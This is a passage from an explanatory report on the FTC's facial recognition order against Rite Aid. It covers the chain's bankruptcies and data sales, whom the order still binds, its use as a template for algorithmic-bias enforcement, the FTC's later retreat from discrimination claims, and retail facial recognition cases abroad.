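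The lack of a civil penalty on the data security count is more puzzling, because violating the 2010 order could have led to one. The BL:UF's *The FTC Banned Rite Aid From Using Facial Recognition for Five Years*, an article from a small news site, suggests that the bankruptcy was the likely reason, but notes that the FTC never said so. The explanation is plausible. According to Rite Aid's *Second Amended Disclosure Statement* (2025), the company entered its first bankruptcy with about $4 billion in debt and more than 1,600 lawsuits over opioids. A penalty would have been one more claim among many, and collecting it could have left less for other creditors. It would not have compensated the customers whom employees had wrongly accused, since civil penalties go to the Treasury.

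### The end of the stores

Rite Aid left its first bankruptcy on August 30, 2024, owned by its former creditors. Fortune's *Rite Aid CFO promoted to CEO as drug store chain exits bankruptcy* (2024) reports that the chief financial officer took over as chief executive. The 2024 order had named the previous chief executive, Jeffrey Stein, to certify compliance but allowed for a replacement.

The recovery failed within months. Rite Aid said suppliers had tightened their credit terms, shelves had emptied and sales had fallen. The company filed for bankruptcy again on May 5, 2025, with 1,277 stores. All had closed or changed hands by October, when Retail TouchPoints' *Rite Aid IP, Private Label Brands up for Sale* (2025) reported that the brand was for sale. The five-year ban had applied to operating Rite Aid stores for about 19 months.

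Rite Aid sold much of its customer data. CVS, Walgreens and other chains bought the prescription files of more than 800 pharmacies. In December 2025, Rite Aid asked the bankruptcy court to approve a $7.8 million sale of customer loyalty data, trademarks, domain names and mobile apps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Seeks Nod on $7.8 Million Intellectual Property Sale* (2025). The buyer was a company called Rite Aid LLC, also known as PMDLabs.

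When Rite Aid was selling nearly everything it owned, the facial recognition images should not have been among the assets, because the deadline for deleting them had passed in spring 2024. Without that deadline, the company could still have had the database, which it generally kept indefinitely. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Rite Aid complied, because its sworn statement went to the FTC and the order does not require the statement to be published. Rite Aid's *Privacy Policy* now carries a notice that the company no longer responds to privacy requests.

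### Whom the order still binds

The order applies to Rite Aid's "successors and assigns" but does not define those terms. It requires the company to notify the FTC within 14 days of a bankruptcy filing, or of a sale or dissolution that could affect compliance. It does not give the FTC a veto over buyers.

Part of the corporate group survived and left Chapter 11 on December 31, 2025, according to the *Restructuring Department Bulletin January 2026* (2026) from Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented Rite Aid. Under the plan, the drug wholesaler McKesson would receive the surviving companies, along with a prescription-filling facility in New Jersey and some technology, while the rest of the group wound down. A new owner does not release a company from an order, so any surviving company that the order covered should still be bound. But with the stores gone, the ban has little to apply to.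 The order does not automatically cover McKesson's own business, because it extends to companies that Rite Aid controls, not to a company that controls Rite Aid.

The pharmacy chains are probably not bound either. A buyer of assets does not usually take on the seller's legal obligations, and bankruptcy courts often approve sales free of earlier claims. The FTC would have its best argument for the 64 stores in Idaho, Oregon and Washington that CVS bought as operating businesses, since a buyer that continues the same business looks more like a successor.

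If Rite Aid LLC, which bought the brand, opened an online store under the old name and used face scans to screen customers for fraud, the FTC could argue that the ban on facial recognition on online retail platforms applied. The company could reply that it had bought a name and some data, not the drugstore business whose conduct led to the order.

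## Has the order become a template for enforcement against AI systems?

Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three FTC commissioners who approved the settlement, wanted other companies to treat the order as a model. In his statement, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, he called it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like." He also warned that future offenders should expect an independent assessor to check their use of algorithmic systems. That would go further than Rite Aid's order, which requires an outside assessor only for data security.

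He repeated the message in February 2024 at State of the Net, a technology policy conference in Washington. He told companies whose algorithms may injure people to study the settlement, because the FTC would be "very interested in applying it" (State of the Net, *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya*, transcript, 2024). He hoped the agency would not need it again but suspected it might.

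The law firm Cooley called the settlement a roadmap and advised companies to list every algorithm they used and to retrain or suspend any that were biased. In *Biased AI systems face the music*, an article for the privacy association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan predicted that the case would be the first of many and the start of a "common law of AI governance." He acknowledged that an FTC order binds only the company that accepts it. A consent order also sets no legal precedent, so this one could become a template only if the FTC kept imposing similar terms or other companies adopted them voluntarily.

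### What was new

Morrison Foerster and Cooley described the case as the FTC's first over algorithmic bias. It was also unusual because the FTC sued the company that used the software but took no action against the two vendors that had supplied it.

The FTC had required a company to delete algorithms before the Rite Aid order. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, the California company behind the photo storage app Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and had kept photos it promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures.

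The FTC objected to how Everalbum had obtained and kept its data, and would have had the same objection even if the software had never made a mistake. The Rite Aid case depended on mistakes and on what employees did to customers because of them, so it was relevant to many more companies, including those that had collected their data lawfully.

In July 2024, FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya gave a House subcommittee examples from other fields (*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya, Federal Trade Commission*). Employers had used résumé-screening software that learned from a mostly male workforce and rejected women. Under one lender's pricing model, graduates of historically Black colleges had paid more than similar borrowers to refinance their student loans.

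Some terms of the Rite Aid order would suit hiring software well. An employer can test software before using it, train the staff who rely on it, and let rejected applicants contest the result. The accuracy requirements are harder to transfer. An identity document can usually settle whether two photos show the same person, but an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. An order for hiring software would therefore need its own definition of a mistake.

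### Is biased software an unfair practice?

Section 5 does not mention discrimination, but supporters of using it against biased algorithms argued that it covers any practice that meets the unfairness test. In his testimony, Bedoya said that algorithmic unfairness hurts people "invisibly, at scale, and because of who they are," which makes the injury unavoidable. When software misidentifies a customer more often because of her race, she cannot see its error rate or change her face. If the resulting injury is substantial and the extra errors benefit nobody, the practice is unfair whether or not the company meant to discriminate.

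Republican commissioners had rejected this reasoning before the Rite Aid case. Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, objected to a discrimination count against Passport, a car dealer accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. He wrote that the count would turn Section 5 into "an undefined antidiscrimination statute."

The FTC made the fullest version of this objection official policy in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, announced in August 2026. A disparate-impact claim challenges a neutral policy because it harms one group more than another, without requiring proof of intent. The FTC argues that when Congress bans discrimination, it uses that word and specifies which groups the law protects. Civil rights laws also generally cover a particular field, such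 as housing or credit. Section 5 doesn't mention discrimination or specify protected groups, and it isn't limited to a particular field.

Congress gave the FTC its power over unfair practices in 1938, decades before it passed the main civil rights laws. The agency therefore finds it implausible that Congress meant this power to fill gaps in those laws. It also cites a 2023 decision in which a federal court in Texas rejected a nearly identical theory from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose statute defines unfairness in almost the same words.

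No court has ruled on the FTC's own version of the discrimination count, because the companies facing it settled. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, believed his Democratic colleagues wanted to avoid a ruling. In August 2024, the FTC brought almost identical cases against two car dealers on consecutive days. Ferguson (2024) pointed out that it included the discrimination count against Coulter, which had settled, but omitted it against Asbury, which intended to fight the case.

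The Rite Aid settlement also avoided a court ruling. The commission's vote was 3-0, but its only members in December 2023 were three Democrats: Bedoya, Lina Khan and Rebecca Slaughter. The vote therefore doesn't show that Republicans accepted the theory.

The objection is strong against the Passport count, in which the FTC treated the difference in prices as the unfair practice, but much weaker against the Rite Aid count. In the Rite Aid count, the unfair practice was running an unreliable system without precautions, and the injuries included searches and expulsions that would have harmed customers of any race. The alerts from the Bronx enrollment would support the charge even without the allegations about race and sex.

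Phillips himself accepted that the unfairness power covers poor data security, which Section 5 does not mention either. Careless use of facial recognition is similar, because in both cases a company exposes people to harm it could have foreseen and reduced.

The current FTC may see the distinction too. Its policy statement lists earlier complaints with unfair-discrimination counts, including one from October 2023 and another from January 2024, but omits the Rite Aid complaint, which was filed between them. Calling Rite Aid a discrimination case, as the law firms did, therefore makes its legal basis sound more vulnerable than it is.

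The statistical evidence of bias in the Rite Aid case would probably carry less weight under the FTC's new policy. The agency now criticizes a common method of inferring people's race from their surnames and addresses. Against Rite Aid, it relied on the racial makeup of neighborhoods and on whether names were typically masculine or feminine.

### The cases that followed

Four later settlements show what the FTC did next with AI products:

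| Company | Allegation | Legal basis | Closest resemblance to Rite Aid's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr, September 2024 | Its AI writing tool let subscribers produce fake reviews | Unfairness | A ban, on offering AI-generated reviews |
| Evolv, November 2024 | It exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons | Deception | Evidence required, but only for advertising claims |
| IntelliVision, December 2024 | It made false or unsupported claims about its facial recognition software | Deception | Testing required, but only for advertising claims |
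| Workado, April 2025 | It claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text | Deception | Evidence required, but only for advertising claims |

The IntelliVision case is the closest comparison, and the FTC referred to the Rite Aid case when announcing it. According to the FTC, IntelliVision lacked evidence for its advertised claims that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The software did not rank among the top 100 algorithms in NIST's tests. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and computer-generated variants of those images.

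Under the order, IntelliVision may advertise accuracy or lack of bias only if it has reliable tests to support the claim. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* explains that the company must record how it tested the software and how many images and people the tests included. These records could help a store choose a better product. But IntelliVision can comply by making no such claims, whereas Rite Aid would have to test a system before using it, regardless of any claims made about it.

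Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported this case because IntelliVision had not said which definition of bias it meant, so it had to be able to support any reasonable reading of its claim, including equal error rates across groups. He did not accept that software is biased whenever those rates differ. Other definitions might consider the developers' intentions, their efforts to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects something real in the data.

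The vote was 5-0. Deception cases allow commissioners who disagree about fairness to agree on a result, because the company's own advertising sets the standard. But a company can avoid liability by promising little. Rite Aid's first vendor had disclaimed responsibility for misidentifications, so a deception case would have been of little use against it.

### New leadership and new priorities

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and in March President Trump dismissed Bedoya and Slaughter. In April, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws on the basis of disparate impact. The FTC soon dropped its remaining discrimination count against Asbury, which it had brought under a credit discrimination law, and said it had no evidence of intentional discrimination.

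The August 2026 policy statement went further than the executive order required. The FTC said it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. With the statement, the FTC announced that it had agreed to relax some obligations in the settlements with Passport, another dealer called Napleton and a person formerly associated with Coulter, but it did not mention Rite Aid.

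*The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, called the statement an attack on civil rights enforcement. A later Commission could reverse the statement. For now, the FTC could still bring a case like Count I over careless use of facial recognition, but it would be unlikely to allege racial disparities or to require tests for them, which Bedoya had considered central to the model.

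In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation," according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC canceled the Rytr order in December 2025. Christopher Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, said it was wrong to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" and that the agency would instead target fraud and "tangible consumer harm."

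This reasoning does not undermine the Rite Aid case. The FTC had objected to Rytr's product because of what subscribers might do with it, but Rite Aid's own employees had searched a child and called the police on an innocent customer. Still, we can infer little about the current Commission's view of the Rite Aid order from its survival, because the stores have closed and the order now burdens hardly anyone.

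Future orders may also be shorter. MLex (2026) reported in June that Ferguson had asked staff to reconsider the FTC's standard 20-year term. Under a ten-year order with the same five-year ban, a company would face conditions on facial recognition for five years after the ban ended, instead of at least 15.

Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* concluded after the Rytr decision that the agency appeared to have largely stopped suing AI companies over what their products can do. The agency is still interested in AI, however. In July 2026, it proposed a policy stating that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. In October, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law.

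### Facial recognition in stores today

Retailers have continued to use watchlists. In July 2026, *Grocery Outlet uses facial recognition technology at some Bay Area stores* (Yu, 2026) reported that some of the supermarket chain's stores were using SAFR Guard software to identify people on watchlists and deter shoplifting. A small sign near the entrance told customers about it. Wegmans, another supermarket chain, had signs about biometric data in its New York City stores by January 2026. Since 2021, the city has required businesses that collect such data to post notices.

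Local rules vary widely. Portland, Oregon, has prohibited private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public since 2021. In neighboring Washington state, the technology was "virtually unregulated," according to The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026). A store there would have to comply with Section 5 but not with the detailed conditions the FTC imposed on Rite Aid.

The best evidence for retailers' claim that the technology works comes from New Zealand. In 2024, the grocery company Foodstuffs North Island ran a six-month trial in 25 supermarkets, and the country's Privacy Commissioner examined the results. The system reduced serious harmful behavior by an estimated 16%, according to an evaluation. Neither Rite Aid nor the FTC published a comparable figure for Rite Aid's stores.

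The supermarkets did not share watchlists, and the system deleted almost all images of other shoppers within a minute. Two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. In June 2025, the Commissioner found that the trial complied with New Zealand's privacy law, largely because of such safeguards.

Staff confirmed 1,208 of the system's 1,742 alerts. The unconfirmed 31% is a substantial share even under careful conditions. But stores averaged only about three alerts a week, compared with about ten at Rite Aid by the rough estimate from the Bronx figures, even though supermarkets are generally busier than drugstores. Separate watchlists probably helped by keeping each list short, but they also make the system less useful against thieves who move between stores.

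Human checks did not prevent every mistake. During the trial, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua wrongly identified a Māori shopper, Te Ani Solomon, as someone they had banned. The SmarterArticles blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes a similar mistake at a Sainsbury's in London, where staff ordered Warren Rajah to leave after an alert about someone else. Sainsbury's apologized and offered him a £75 voucher. Both the supermarket and Facewatch, which supplied the system, said the technology had worked and staff had approached the wrong man.

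That explanation may be true, but it would matter little under an order like Rite Aid's. The required tests must reproduce the role of employees, because a customer suffers the same injury whether the software or a guard confuses two faces.

In April 2025, staff at a B&M store in Cardiff turned Byron Long away because of a different mistake. They told him he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Security footage showed that he had taken one packet of cat treats and paid for it. Facewatch again blamed human error.

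If the system recognized Long correctly, more accurate matching software would not have helped him, because the accusation behind the alert was false. A written enrollment notice like the one Rite Aid's order requires would have let him ask the store to check its footage before he came back.
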